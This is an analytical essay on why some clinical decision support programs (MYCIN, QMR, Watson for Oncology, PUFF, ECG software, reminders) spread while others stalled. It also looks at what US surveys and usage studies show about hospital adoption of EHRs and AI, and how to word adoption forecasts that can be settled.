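Other cancer programs had histories much like ONCOCIN's. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* describes a breast cancer program called OncoDoc2, which clinicians at the Tenon hospital in Paris used routinely from February 2007 to October 2009 to make 1,886 decisions. A 2023 review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, found that such systems are often prototypes used in only one hospital, region or country. Cancer specialists don't seem to object to electronic guidance in itself. *Uptake of a web-based oncology protocol system*, a study of the online protocol library eviQ, cites some evidence that clinicians readily adopt electronic systems for cancer treatment.

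### The later careers of the Leeds program and INTERNIST-1

The Leeds program for abdominal pain got much further than MYCIN, because doctors in many hospitals used it on real patients during trials. But by 2006 it was "scarcely used" despite decades of development and testing, according to *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006).

One likely reason is that a hospital could get much of the benefit without a computer. In the eight-centre trial, the structured paper form alone produced more than half of the improvement in doctors' accuracy, and forms were cheap to print. Entering findings into the computer also took time that junior doctors in an emergency department often didn't have. Later, ultrasound and CT scans let doctors look for an inflamed appendix directly, which probably weakened the case for calculating the probability of appendicitis from symptoms.

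Liu and colleagues argue more generally that developers of decision tools have often started from the technology without checking that clinicians had a problem it could solve. They also list reasons an accurate tool can fail to change anything. Clinicians may not open it. Its advice may arrive after they have decided, be too badly worded to persuade them, or call for a drug they can't afford to prescribe. In some places, clinicians may already be doing as well as circumstances allow.

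INTERNIST-1's developers at the University of Pittsburgh had judged it unfit for clinical use, and in the 1980s they turned its disease profiles into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. They also changed their minds about what such a program was for. Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie explained why in their 1990 paper, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They rejected the model in which a physician who cannot solve a case gives the computer all the facts and waits for the answer, as a visitor to an oracle would.

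Miller and Masarie thought this misjudged both the physician and the program. The physician has met the patient and knows far more about the case than anyone could type into a program, including which findings to doubt. The program has a large store of facts but can't detect when a case is beyond its abilities. They wanted the physician to stay in charge and to use the program for smaller questions. QMR could list the findings to expect in a given disease, or suggest what might link two findings that rarely occur together. It could still analyse a whole case, but this was now only one of its functions.

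This sensible redesign made QMR more like a reference book than a consultant. The program also overcame the obstacle that had stopped ONCOCIN, since it ran on ordinary computers and had a commercial publisher, First DataBank. It still didn't become part of routine care, and the publisher eventually stopped selling it. To use it, a physician had to find a case puzzling enough to open a separate program and enter the findings in its vocabulary, and most cases don't seem that puzzling to their physicians.

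Shortliffe, who had led the work on both MYCIN and ONCOCIN, came to a similar conclusion. He said in the 2007 discussion that the idea of stand-alone consultation programs had been discredited by the late 1980s, and that advice had to come through the systems clinicians use to keep records and order tests and drugs. He thought many of the remaining obstacles were political, financial or cultural, and said many health care leaders still treated spending on computers as optional.

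### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s IBM tried again, with far more money, to build a program that could act as a consultant to doctors. Its question-answering system, Watson, had become famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then worked with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to build Watson for Oncology. Given the details of a patient's cancer, the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those it advised against.

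Accounts of Watson's success differ. The 2023 review of cancer systems called it the most common system of its type, with widespread use in the United States and Asia. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a research workshop report, mentions that several academic medical centres had adopted it. But Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz found in their 2017 STAT investigation, *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care*, that only a few dozen hospitals worldwide had adopted it after three years on sale, while the United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals. These accounts are compatible because most cancer decision tools never leave the hospital that built them, so a product in a few dozen hospitals can easily be the most common one.

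Watson for Oncology had the commercial backing that ONCOCIN lacked, but it saved its users little work. Staff often had to enter patients' details by hand because the program did not connect well with hospital records. Oncologists still had to make their own decisions, and many already had colleagues to discuss them with. The advice also reflected practice at one New York hospital. Ross and Swetlitz reported that a Danish hospital dropped the program after oncologists there agreed with only about a third of its recommendations. In 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business to an investment firm.

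As recently as 2021, the review *Computer-Based Decision Tools for Shared Therapeutic Decision-making in Oncology* described the level of adoption of such programs among cancer specialists as unclear.

### Four tools that became routine

PUFF is the most informative of the successes because it came from the same laboratory as MYCIN and used the same software. The Stanford group had removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the software that applied them, which they called EMYCIN. They then worked with a lung specialist at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to add rules for interpreting lung function tests, in which a patient breathes into an instrument that measures the volume and speed of the air. Janice Aikins and three colleagues described the result in *PUFF: An Expert System for Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Data* (1983).

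The laboratory's instruments and technicians already produced the measurements, and PUFF turned them into a written report, which a physician checked and signed. This saved the physician, whose acceptance mattered most, from having to write the report. PUFF was also small enough for its developers to rewrite it in BASIC, a simple programming language, and run it on the hospital's own minicomputer, which MYCIN's team had thought unrealistic for their program. Research funds paid for the development, and laboratories later bought a commercial version. Enrico Coiera's textbook *Guide to Health Informatics* (2003) reports that it was sold to hundreds of sites around the world.

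PUFF's success shows that MYCIN's reasoning method was not what held it back, but lung tests also suited that method better than most medical problems do. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, EMYCIN works best when the possible conclusions form a fixed list, the data describe a single moment, and the problem is narrow enough to finish the rules in a reasonable time. A lung test meets all three conditions, whereas a patient with a serious infection changes from day to day and new drugs keep appearing.

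Computer reading of electrocardiograms removed the same kind of work on a far larger scale. The electrodes supply the data, so nobody types anything except the patient's details. The computer measures the waves, which a physician would otherwise do with a ruler or by eye, and drafts an interpretation for the physician to confirm or correct. In the 1970s many hospitals sent their recordings by telephone to a central computer. In the 1980s manufacturers began building the software into the recording machine. From then on, hospitals often got the software when they replaced an old machine, without needing a separate budget, a committee to approve an AI program, or physicians who felt they needed advice.

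This may also explain why physicians tolerate the errors. A wrong reading does little harm if the physician is going to look at the tracing anyway, and a correct one saves some writing. A wrong answer from MYCIN, after half an hour of typing, would have been much harder to tolerate. Still, a hurried physician may sign a wrong reading without noticing the error.

Computer reminders began with Clement McDonald, a physician in Indianapolis, who described them in 1976 in *Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man*. His group at the Regenstrief Institute had been building an electronic record for the outpatient clinics of a public hospital. Before a patient's visit, the computer searched the record for situations that called for action, such as a patient taking a drug that can damage the liver. It then printed suggestions for the physician, and staff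 put them with the patient's chart. Laboratory and pharmacy systems supplied part of the data and clerks typed in the rest from forms, so the physician only had to read the printed sheet.

McDonald's program used 390 rules and MYCIN used almost 500, so the two projects required a similar amount of written medical knowledge. But MYCIN was for physicians who didn't know the best treatment, while McDonald assumed that physicians usually knew what to do and sometimes forgot, because nobody can keep track of so many details for so many patients. A physician can accept a reminder without admitting ignorance, and a rule about an overdue test seldom needs a specialist to defend it.

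Reminders spread slowly at first because they depend on searching electronic records, which few clinics had. Research grants and a private foundation supported the work in Indianapolis. The US Department of Veterans Affairs later built reminders into its national record system, and commercial vendors included them in theirs. By then, buyers were paying for a record system that included reminders.

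Drug-interaction checks spread mainly through pharmacies. Stanford researchers had built an early version in the 1970s, before MYCIN, but pharmacies bought computers to print labels, keep lists of each customer's medicines and bill insurers. When pharmacists entered a prescription for those purposes, they also supplied all the information an interaction check needs. Without the check, pharmacists would sometimes have searched reference books for interactions, but more often nobody would have looked. A 1990 US law then required states to have pharmacists screen Medicaid patients' prescriptions for such problems, which gave the remaining pharmacies another reason to buy the software.

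These checks also dealt better with knowledge going out of date. CancerNetwork's *Computerized Data Systems Enhance Guidelines Accessibility* describes a cancer treatment system that checked for interactions through an electronic link to First DataBank, which also published QMR. First DataBank supplied current information on all of a patient's medicines, not only those for cancer. A company like this can employ pharmacists to update one list and charge thousands of customers for it. First DataBank could not make QMR profitable in the same way, probably because so few physicians used QMR often enough to need it.

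### The cases side by side

| Program | Who entered the data | Work it removed | Who paid | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Physician, by answering typed questions | None | Research funders | No routine use |
| ONCOCIN | Physician, on a screen copy of the usual form | Paper form and dictated note | Research funders | Clinic use at Stanford only |
| Leeds program | Doctor or research assistant | None | Mainly public funds | Trials in many hospitals, scarcely used by 2006 |
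| INTERNIST-1 and QMR | Physician | Some searching in textbooks | Research funders, then buyers of QMR | INTERNIST-1 stayed in research; QMR sold, then withdrawn |
| Watson for Oncology | Hospital staff, often by hand | Some searching of the literature | Hospitals | A few dozen hospitals by 2017 |
| PUFF | Instruments and technicians | Drafting the report | Research funders, then laboratories | Hundreds of sites |
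| ECG reading | The recording machine | Measuring and drafting the reading | Hospitals and practices, in the price of the machine | More than 100 million readings a year by 2006 |
| Reminders | Laboratory and pharmacy systems, clerks | Searching the chart | Research funders, then buyers of record systems | A common function of record systems |
| Interaction checks | Pharmacist or prescriber, while processing the prescription | Looking up drug combinations | Pharmacies and hospitals, in the price of their software | Routine in pharmacies and prescribing software |

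The clearest difference between the tools that spread and the programs that stalled is how much extra data clinicians had to enter. The four tools that spread required little beyond what somebody was already recording for another purpose. So did the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals installed despite its poor accuracy. Among the programs that stalled, only ONCOCIN avoided the extra data entry.

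ONCOCIN and Watson for Oncology each had only part of what the successful tools had. ONCOCIN saved physicians work, but no company sold it and hardly any hospital could run it. Watson for Oncology had the backing of one of the world's largest computer companies but saved little work. QMR is a less extreme example of the same problem. These cases suggest that a tool needs both to fit into existing work and to come from someone who will sell and maintain it, though three cases justify only moderate confidence in that conclusion.

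The tools that spread also addressed narrower questions than most of those that stalled, cost little to run once installed, and did not challenge the physician's authority. These features tend to occur together. A program that addresses a narrow question needs less data, so one machine is more likely to hold all of it, and a manufacturer can more easily build the program into a product. The nine cases in the table are too few to show which feature mattered most.

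A tool that adds work for its users can also spread if managers, insurers or governments want it enough. Drug interaction checks interrupt prescribers with warnings, many of them unwelcome, yet hospitals keep the checks switched on. The managers who choose the software are not the clinicians who use it. Staff may, however, ignore much of what such a tool produces.

### How much the pattern can prove

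All the cases in the table are famous for how they turned out, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose developers built 200 narrow tools that took their data automatically and 50 consultation programs that required physicians to answer questions, and that ten of the narrow tools spread but none of the consultation programs did. A historian who looked only at the well-known successes and failures would correctly find that every success was a narrow tool with automatic data, but a new tool of that kind would still have only a 5% chance of spreading.

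A forecaster needs to know how many simple programs failed, but this can't be learned from the histories because a company that abandons a test interpreter rarely publishes an article about it. There may have been hundreds of simple programs that required no typing and saved some work but still disappeared.

Reviews that collect every published system in one specialty partly avoid this problem because they don't choose cases by outcome. Alder, Michel and colleagues (2014), in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, searched three databases, screened more than 10,000 references and found 25 expert systems for diagnosing diseases of the joints and related tissues. Developers had evaluated 19 of the systems, which diagnosed between 43.1% and 99.9% of cases correctly. Alder and colleagues found no articles on how any of the 25 performed in routine practice, though they did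 find one system that a clinic had built into its own information system.

If none of the 25 spread, the success rate for such programs was probably low, but not necessarily zero. With a true rate of 10%, all 25 would fail about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). The 10% starting chance used earlier for a new diagnostic tool is therefore somewhat high but plausible. The calculation also assumes that any successful program would have left published evidence. Researchers get much more credit for describing a new system than for reporting, ten years later, that a clinic still uses it, so some of the 25 may have stayed in use without the search finding them.

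The rheumatology systems give some independent support to the data-entry explanation. Two of the groups that developed or tested them said the time needed to enter data was the most important limit. Alder and colleagues thought a narrow program for interpreting laboratory results had an advantage over broader ones for this reason. They also cited a survey in which developers of medical expert systems considered drug safety, intensive care monitoring and guideline support more promising than diagnosis.

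The reasons people give for a failure also change over time. The workshop report that mentions Watson attributes MYCIN's absence from clinical practice to legal concerns and the 30 minutes it took to enter data. The builders' 1984 account supports the point about time but doesn't give legal concerns as a reason, although Yu and colleagues had earlier listed legal questions as still open. *Artificial intelligence for healthcare*, a 2025 article, says that programs similar to MYCIN saw little use because computers weren't powerful enough. This is partly true, since MYCIN ran slowly on a shared machine and was too big to move. But QMR ran on personal computers and ONCOCIN got its own workstation, and neither spread.

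These explanations lead to different forecasts. If legal worries stopped MYCIN, similar programs should spread if the law changes. If a lack of computing power stopped them, they should have spread in the 1990s, when fast computers became cheap. If having to retype data stopped them, they should spread when they can read the patient's record directly. Only the third prediction is consistent with most of the cases here.

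The builders' account deserves some caution too. They published it when ONCOCIN was already in the clinic, and the faults they found in MYCIN are largely the ones that ONCOCIN corrected. They predicted that physicians on the wards would reject MYCIN, and they were probably right, but they never tested the prediction. Reliance on builders' accounts is a common weakness of the literature on decision support. Wu, Davis and Bell (2012), in *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, found that a large share of the articles from other industries described a single system from the possibly biased viewpoint of its developers or users.

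Wu and colleagues open their article by stating that health care "lags behind many other disciplines in the diffusion of technology". Bonnie Kaplan, who studies the history and evaluation of medical computing, had criticised this framing in *The Computer Prescription* (1995). Writers who describe a lag assume that adoption is the natural and desirable outcome. Historians who start from that assumption look for barriers, such as conservative physicians or poor training, and rarely ask whether the technology was worth having. They also tend to accept the developers' view of its benefits without question.

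Her criticism applies well to the diagnostic programs. A hospital that declined to install MYCIN in 1978 would have avoided hours of typing and rules that were soon out of date. A hospital without the Leeds program could use the paper form. INTERNIST-1's own developers thought it unsafe to rely on. These were reasonable decisions, and calling them a lag ignores what they show about the product. The criticism applies less well to reminders, which were simple and useful but which clinics took up slowly, mainly because the records they depended on did not yet exist.

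A forecaster who assumes that every hospital without a tool is merely late will set the ceiling of the adoption curve at all hospitals. If some hospitals have evaluated the tool and found that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, they shouldn't be counted as eventual adopters unless the tool changes.

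## National surveys: which record features and AI tools were installed

Surveys avoid some of the bias in project histories because surveyors ask the same questions whether or not a hospital bought the tool. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has surveyed US hospitals about their software since 2008, and the CDC surveys office-based physicians. ONC publishes adoption figures from both surveys. Electronic records became nearly universal over this period, but the adoption rate for a given year can differ by more than 40 percentage points depending on what counts as an electronic record.

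### Three definitions of an electronic record

The loosest definition, "any EHR", covers every record system that is at least partly electronic, except those used only for billing. For physicians, a "basic" EHR has seven required functions: patient details, problem lists, medication lists, clinical notes, medication orders, laboratory results and imaging results. The hospital list adds nursing assessments, discharge summaries and advance directives, which record patients' wishes about future care. A "certified" EHR meets federal requirements for functions and security.

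The table combines ONC's physician figures with the hospital figures in its *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). A dash means ONC gives no figure.

| Year | Physicians, any EHR | Physicians, basic | Physicians, certified | Hospitals, basic | Hospitals, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 21% | – | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 42% | 17% | – | 9% | – |
| 2010 | 51% | 28% | – | 16% | – |
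| 2012 | 72% | 40% | – | 44% | 91% |
| 2014 | 83% | 51% | 74% | 76% | 99% |
| 2018 | 90% | – | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 2024 | 95% | – | 91% | – | 99% |

In 2014, 83% of physicians had an EHR by the broadest of three definitions, 74% had a certified product, and 51% had all seven basic functions. At least 23% therefore had a certified product without all seven functions. The same subtraction for 2012 shows that at least 47% of hospitals had a certified product without all the basic functions. Presumably these hospitals had bought software that could do more than they had yet set up.

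A Bass model forecast made in 2008 would have depended heavily on the definition of adoption. Assuming a ceiling near 100%, growth should have been close to its peak and about to slow if 42% of physicians had adopted, but most of the acceleration was still to come if only 17% had. The estimates for hospitals varied even more. Only 9% had a basic EHR in 2008, the figure writers on the subject usually start from. But 7% of hospitals told the AHA that their records were fully electronic and another 69% that they were partly electronic, so about three-quarters had begun to computerise.

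A change of definition in the middle of a series can look like a surge in adoption. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* shows hospital adoption rising from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014 in a single series. According to a note below the figures, ONC counted basic EHRs through 2013 and certified EHRs from 2014. Adoption of basic EHRs reached 76% in 2014, so real growth accounts for 17 of the 38 points and the new definition for the other 21.

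The physician figures in the same series are more misleading. They rise from 48% to 74% in the same year, but the share with a basic EHR rose only to 51%, so 23 of the 26 points came from the change of definition. Anyone who fitted a curve to the published figures, or credited a policy with the jump, would mostly have been explaining that change rather than growth in adoption.

Smaller errors can also change whether a forecast counts as correct. In the older series, the share of physicians with a certified EHR drops from 79% in 2018 to 72% in 2019, then rises to 78% in 2021. ONC attributes the dip to the 15% of physicians who answered "don't know" in 2019, many of whom probably had certified software. ONC's 2026 page also gives 82% for 2018 instead of 79%, so whether a forecast of more than 80% for that year was correct depends on which federal page is used.

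The national figures also don't cover all of medicine. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Data Brief*, reported that in 2024, 68% of US substance use and mental health treatment facilities kept only electronic records, and another 25% used both electronic and paper records. Most of these facilities could not claim money under the HITECH Act, the 2009 law that paid hospitals and physicians to adopt certified EHRs. A forecaster who applied the 99% figure for general hospitals to all of health care would have overestimated adoption at these facilities.

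### Which features came early

The features of electronic records spread at different times, and hospitals generally started with those that displayed information. More than three-quarters already had laboratory and radiology reports on screen in 2008, which helps explain why so many called their records partly electronic.

Order entry, in which clinicians type orders for drugs and tests into the computer, came later. BenefitsPRO (2009) reported that about 20% of hospitals had fully implemented order entry and clinical decision support. Fewer than 2% had a comprehensive EHR, which required more functions than a basic EHR and required them in every major clinical unit instead of just one. Over 70% of hospitals without an EHR said they lacked the capital to buy one.

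Hospitals needed electronic medication orders to count as having a basic EHR, so later figures for basic EHRs set a minimum for order entry. At least 44% of hospitals must have had electronic medication orders in 2012, at least 76% in 2014 and at least 98% in 2018. The true shares were probably higher in the early years, since a hospital with order entry but no electronic nursing assessments would not have counted.

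Electronic prescribing, in which the physician's computer sends a prescription to the pharmacy, grew fastest. The share of US physicians prescribing this way through an EHR rose from about 7% at the end of 2008 to about 70% by the spring of 2014. Barcode checks, in which a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it, had reached about half of hospitals by 2011 and more than 90% by 2016. Order entry with decision support was less common in 2011, when about a third of hospitals had it.

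Exchange of records between organisations came last. In 2023 about 70% of hospitals could at least sometimes find, send and receive records and add outside records to their own, but only about 43% did all four routinely. Similarly, nearly all hospitals let patients view their records online in 2024, but fewer (84%) let them send the records to a third party, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

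This order fits the pattern in the project histories fairly well. Hospitals first put on screen the results that laboratory machines and scanners already produced, so clinicians had little to type. Order entry moved work to physicians. Exchange required other organisations to have compatible systems and to want to share, which no hospital could arrange by itself. But barcode checks became nearly universal even though they gave nurses an extra step at every dose, probably because hospital managers wanted them, as with drug-interaction checks.

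These figures are evidence that capabilities spread at different speeds. Nearly all hospitals had a certified EHR by 2014, yet nine years later fewer than half routinely exchanged records in all four ways. A forecaster who correctly predicted the spread of EHRs could still have been wrong by a decade or more about when one of their features would spread.

### AI tools in hospitals

The AHA's survey now also covers predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI estimates a probability, such as a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis. Generative AI produces text, such as a draft letter or note.

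ONC's brief on predictive AI reports that 66% of hospitals had it in their EHR in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Its definition includes statistical formulas that do not learn from data, such as APACHE IV, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a 2024 figure of 52% for machine learning alone.

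ONC's brief also breaks predictive AI down by function, but as shares of the hospitals that had any predictive AI. Multiplying by the overall rate gives approximate shares of all hospitals:

| Use of predictive AI | Of hospitals with predictive AI, 2023 | Of hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Of all hospitals, 2024 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 65% |
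| Finding high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | 62% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | 43% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% |

Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose by 25 points from 2023 to 2024, while the share using it for scheduling rose by 16 and for treatment advice by two. Billing was a less common use than treatment advice in 2023 but a much more common one in 2024. The most common use was still clinical, and nearly all of these hospitals already used predictive AI for it. Many were probably running a sepsis model or similar tool that came with their EHR.

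Generative AI started later and spread faster. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had a large language model in their EHR in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. If all of those plans had been carried out, 56% of hospitals would have had one in 2025.

The 2025 survey put generative AI adoption at US hospitals at 77%, which *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) describes as far above the earlier projection. Most of the 21-point excess arose because the 77% includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure left out. Adoption of tools within the EHR was 61%, about five points above hospitals' stated plans. Those plans were a good guide here, at least one year ahead.

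Even on the narrower definition, generative AI adoption rose almost 30 percentage points in one year, while the share of hospitals with a basic EHR never rose more than 17 points in a year. The comparison slightly favors generative AI, because a hospital needed ten functions to count as having a basic EHR but only one generative tool to count as an adopter.

For most hospitals that tool was an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2025, 73% of hospitals reported using AI this way, almost as many as reported using any generative AI. Richwine and colleagues found that other uses of generative AI were much less common, with 45% of hospitals using it to suggest billing codes from the chart, 42% to draft messages to patients, 34% to write discharge summaries and 26% to summarise charts when a patient moved to another setting. All of these tasks require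 a language model to read or write medical text, which current models do well, so differences in capability can't explain much of the gap between 73% and 26%.

A hospital's EHR vendor explains more. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using Epic, the market-leading EHR, had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Generative AI within the EHR was present at 49% of Epic's customers and 16% of its rival Oracle's. Epic's customers are larger and richer on average, but after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found a difference of about 20 percentage points for both kinds of AI in 2025.

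Hospitals' use of AI to recommend treatments depends especially on their EHR vendor. In 2024, 53% of hospitals that used predictive AI from their EHR developer used it to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that used predictive AI only from other sources. Anyone forecasting this use should therefore watch what Epic and its competitors include in their products, because few hospitals seem to look for it elsewhere.

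### Do notes and billing lead diagnosis and treatment?

Forecasters often expect AI to take over paperwork before it takes part in medical decisions. Three recent surveys provide evidence on this, though each covers a different population.

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of members of the Scottsdale Institute, a group of US non-profit health systems. A health system usually owns several hospitals. Of the 67 members, 43 completed the survey. For each of 37 uses of AI, they reported whether they were developing or piloting it, had deployed it in limited areas, or had deployed it fully.

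The third survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered at least in part in January and February 2026. It lists uses of AI that physicians say they have incorporated into their own practice.

| Function | Hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Health systems with at least limited deployment, 2024 (Poon and colleagues) | Physicians, 2026 (American Medical Association) |
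|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 73% (ambient scribes) | 60% (ambient scribes) | 28% (with billing codes and charts) |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | 67% (sepsis) | – |
| Diagnosis | 55% (reading images) | 90% (imaging) | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |
| Billing | 53% | 45% (coding) | – |
| Scheduling | 53% | 10% (patient visits) | – |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | – | – |

AI for note-writing is more widely adopted than AI for treatment advice, by 32 points among hospitals. It also leads AI for diagnosis, by 18 points among hospitals and 11 among physicians. Billing and scheduling tools lead treatment advice by 12 points, but they are slightly behind image reading and 17 points behind risk prediction. The idea that paperwork tools spread first therefore holds for scribes but not as a general rule.

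Like the electrocardiogram software of the 1970s, image reading and risk prediction tools get their data automatically, in their case from the scanner or the EHR, and a clinician looks at the result before acting on it. Note-writing tools also need little extra data entry, because they work from a conversation that would have taken place anyway. Whether a tool needs extra data entry seems to distinguish the more widely adopted functions at least as well as whether its purpose is clinical or administrative. However, scheduling and billing tools also take their data automatically and are no more widely adopted.

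In the physician survey, the most common use of AI was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. This use further blurs the distinction, because a physician who looks up the standard treatment for a condition is getting something close to treatment advice. But the physician chooses the question and decides whether the answer applies, much as Miller and Masarie wanted when they turned INTERNIST-1 into a reference tool. Surveys that cover only AI that "recommends treatments" may miss much of this use.

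Deployment did not follow success closely either. Poon and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how well each category of AI had worked. Of those active in clinical documentation, 53% reported a high degree of success, compared with 19% for clinical diagnosis, although 90% of systems had deployed imaging AI somewhere. These ratings are weak evidence about whether the tools helped, because they are the opinions of the executives responsible and only about 26 systems rated diagnosis. They are better evidence that organisations install and keep AI that they are not very pleased with.

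### What a survey answer can hide

The AHA sends its questionnaire to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about health IT complete it, typically the chief information officer. This person should know which products the hospital has bought but may not know how many nurses use them, and has some reason to present the hospital as modern.

About half of hospitals respond: 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Researchers give more weight to respondents that resemble the missing hospitals in size, ownership and location, but they can't correct for a difference in enthusiasm between otherwise similar hospitals. If 77% of respondents had generative AI in 2025 but 50% of nonrespondents did, the true national share would be about 65%. Nobody knows whether the gap is that large, and the sampling error researchers usually report does not account for it.

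Hospitals also don't all adopt tools independently, since about 70% belong to multi-hospital systems. The 2024 survey question on generative AI referred to the "hospital or health system". If a company that owned 150 of the roughly 4,400 hospitals in the survey's population bought one product for all of them, the national share could rise by more than three percentage points. ONC thinks such decisions produced part of the growth in billing tools. The Bass model's smooth curve assumes many separate adopters, so it will probably understate how suddenly these shares can change.

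A survey can overstate adoption by asking about any use at all. In 2025 the AHA asked hospitals to tick every purpose to which they were "currently applying" AI. A hospital where one clinic was trying out a scribe could tick the same box as a hospital where every physician had one. All 43 systems in Poon and colleagues' study were at least developing or piloting scribes, but only 60% had deployed them anywhere, and 14% had deployed them fully. If limited deployment reached a fifth of clinicians on average, and the systems were of equal size, only about 23% of clinicians would have had a scribe.

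This probably explains part of the difference between the 73% of hospitals with ambient scribes and the 28% of physicians who used AI for documentation. The physician survey also included people in solo and group practices, which may buy such tools later than hospitals.

Changes to a survey's questions can produce an apparent decline. In 2024, about 69% of hospitals reported having predictive AI within their EHR, counting "don't know" as no. In 2025, 57% did. The AHA had added a separate question about AI outside the EHR, and some respondents may have reported their tools there instead. Hospitals had probably not removed their models. Some respondents also contradicted themselves in 2025, when 1,712 hospitals reported at least one use of predictive AI but only 1,605 said they had any.

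People can interpret even a clear label differently. Poon and colleagues found that 10% of health systems had deployed AI to automate the scheduling of patient visits, whereas 53% of hospitals in the AHA's survey used AI to "facilitate scheduling". The AHA gave predicting missed appointments as an example, but Poon and colleagues asked about that separately and found that 31% of health systems had deployed it.

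News reports and summaries lose more of the detail. The American Medical Association's headline is that 81% of physicians use AI, compared with 38% in 2023. But that 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, an answer physicians couldn't give in 2023. The other 72% named a use, so 72% is the proper figure to compare with 38%. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reported that 75% of 120 health systems had implemented AI or planned to. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* described the same 75% as "now using" it.

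### Wording a question that can be settled

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that "most US hospitals will use AI for treatment decisions by the end of 2027". In 2025, 41% of hospitals used AI to recommend treatments, and 54% used it for clinical decision support, which includes some treatment advice. Nobody could settle the forecast fairly, because a judge could already have answered no based on the first figure or yes based on the second.

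A forecast question should instead copy the wording of a survey question that researchers will ask again, and name the population, the denominator, the year of the data and the publication that will settle it. The AHA's survey is a reasonable choice for hospitals, since the American Hospital Association (2026) lists its AI questions among those it asks every year. A better version of the forecast would be:

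> In the AHA's 2027 Information Technology Survey, will at least 50% of non-federal acute care hospitals report using AI from their EHR developer or any other source to recommend treatments?

The forecaster should add that the percentage is a weighted share of all hospitals that answered the AI questions, with "don't know" counted as no, and that the result will be judged by the first estimate that ONC or its researchers publish. Otherwise, someone could calculate the percentage among only the hospitals that already have predictive AI, which would have made it 13 points higher in 2024. A later revision could also reverse the answer, as could have happened with physicians' certified EHRs in 2018.

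This question still measures only whether a hospital has the tool somewhere. To forecast how much of patient care AI affects, a forecaster needs a different measure, such as the share of health systems that have fully deployed a tool or the share of visits for which it drafted the note. Fewer organisations publish these figures, so the more relevant questions are harder to resolve.

The forecaster also needs to decide in advance what to do if the survey changes. ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is the office's last formal report on EHR adoption in hospitals, so a question that depended on a 2026 edition could not be resolved. If the AHA rewrites or drops its item on treatment advice, canceling the question is usually fairest. Switching to the nearest available number could introduce an error as large as the 21 points that a new definition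 added to hospital EHR adoption in 2014.

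## Usage records: how often installed tools are used

Software logs can show how often staff use the tools their hospital has installed, but researchers have not analysed them much. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 hospital studies, of which 52% used surveys or questionnaires and only 19% analysed system data. When researchers have looked at logs, they have usually found much less use than installation figures suggest.

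### Uptake in published trials

*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest estimate, pooled from 55 controlled studies of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. Average uptake, meaning the share of opportunities to use a tool in which clinicians used it, was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

This average combines three different measures. Uptake averaged 26.1% in studies that counted events, such as the share of alerts that got a response, 32.9% in those that counted patients or visits, and 65.6% in those that counted clinicians. A clinician who used the tool even once during the study counted as a user, so about a third never used it at all. The studies lasted about ten months on average, and someone who tried a tool once in the first week counted the same as someone who used it every day.

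True uptake is probably below 34.2%. Of 443 studies that otherwise qualified for the review, only 55 (12.4%) reported uptake, and researchers have less reason to publish a figure that makes their tool look bad. If uptake averaged 20% in the other 388, the average across all 443 would be about 22%. The tools' developers also helped write 48 of the 55 studies, and they probably gave users more encouragement and help than an ordinary hospital would.

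Uptake varied so much between studies that the average is a poor forecast for any particular tool. Kouri and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation and found two clearly associated with higher uptake. The first was checking beforehand that the patient data the tool needed were available and reliable. The odds of use were about three times as high when teams had done this. The second was dealing with other obstacles to the change the team wanted, such as the cost of a drug. Neither feature concerns the quality of the advice, which fits the weak link between accuracy and adoption in the earlier cases.

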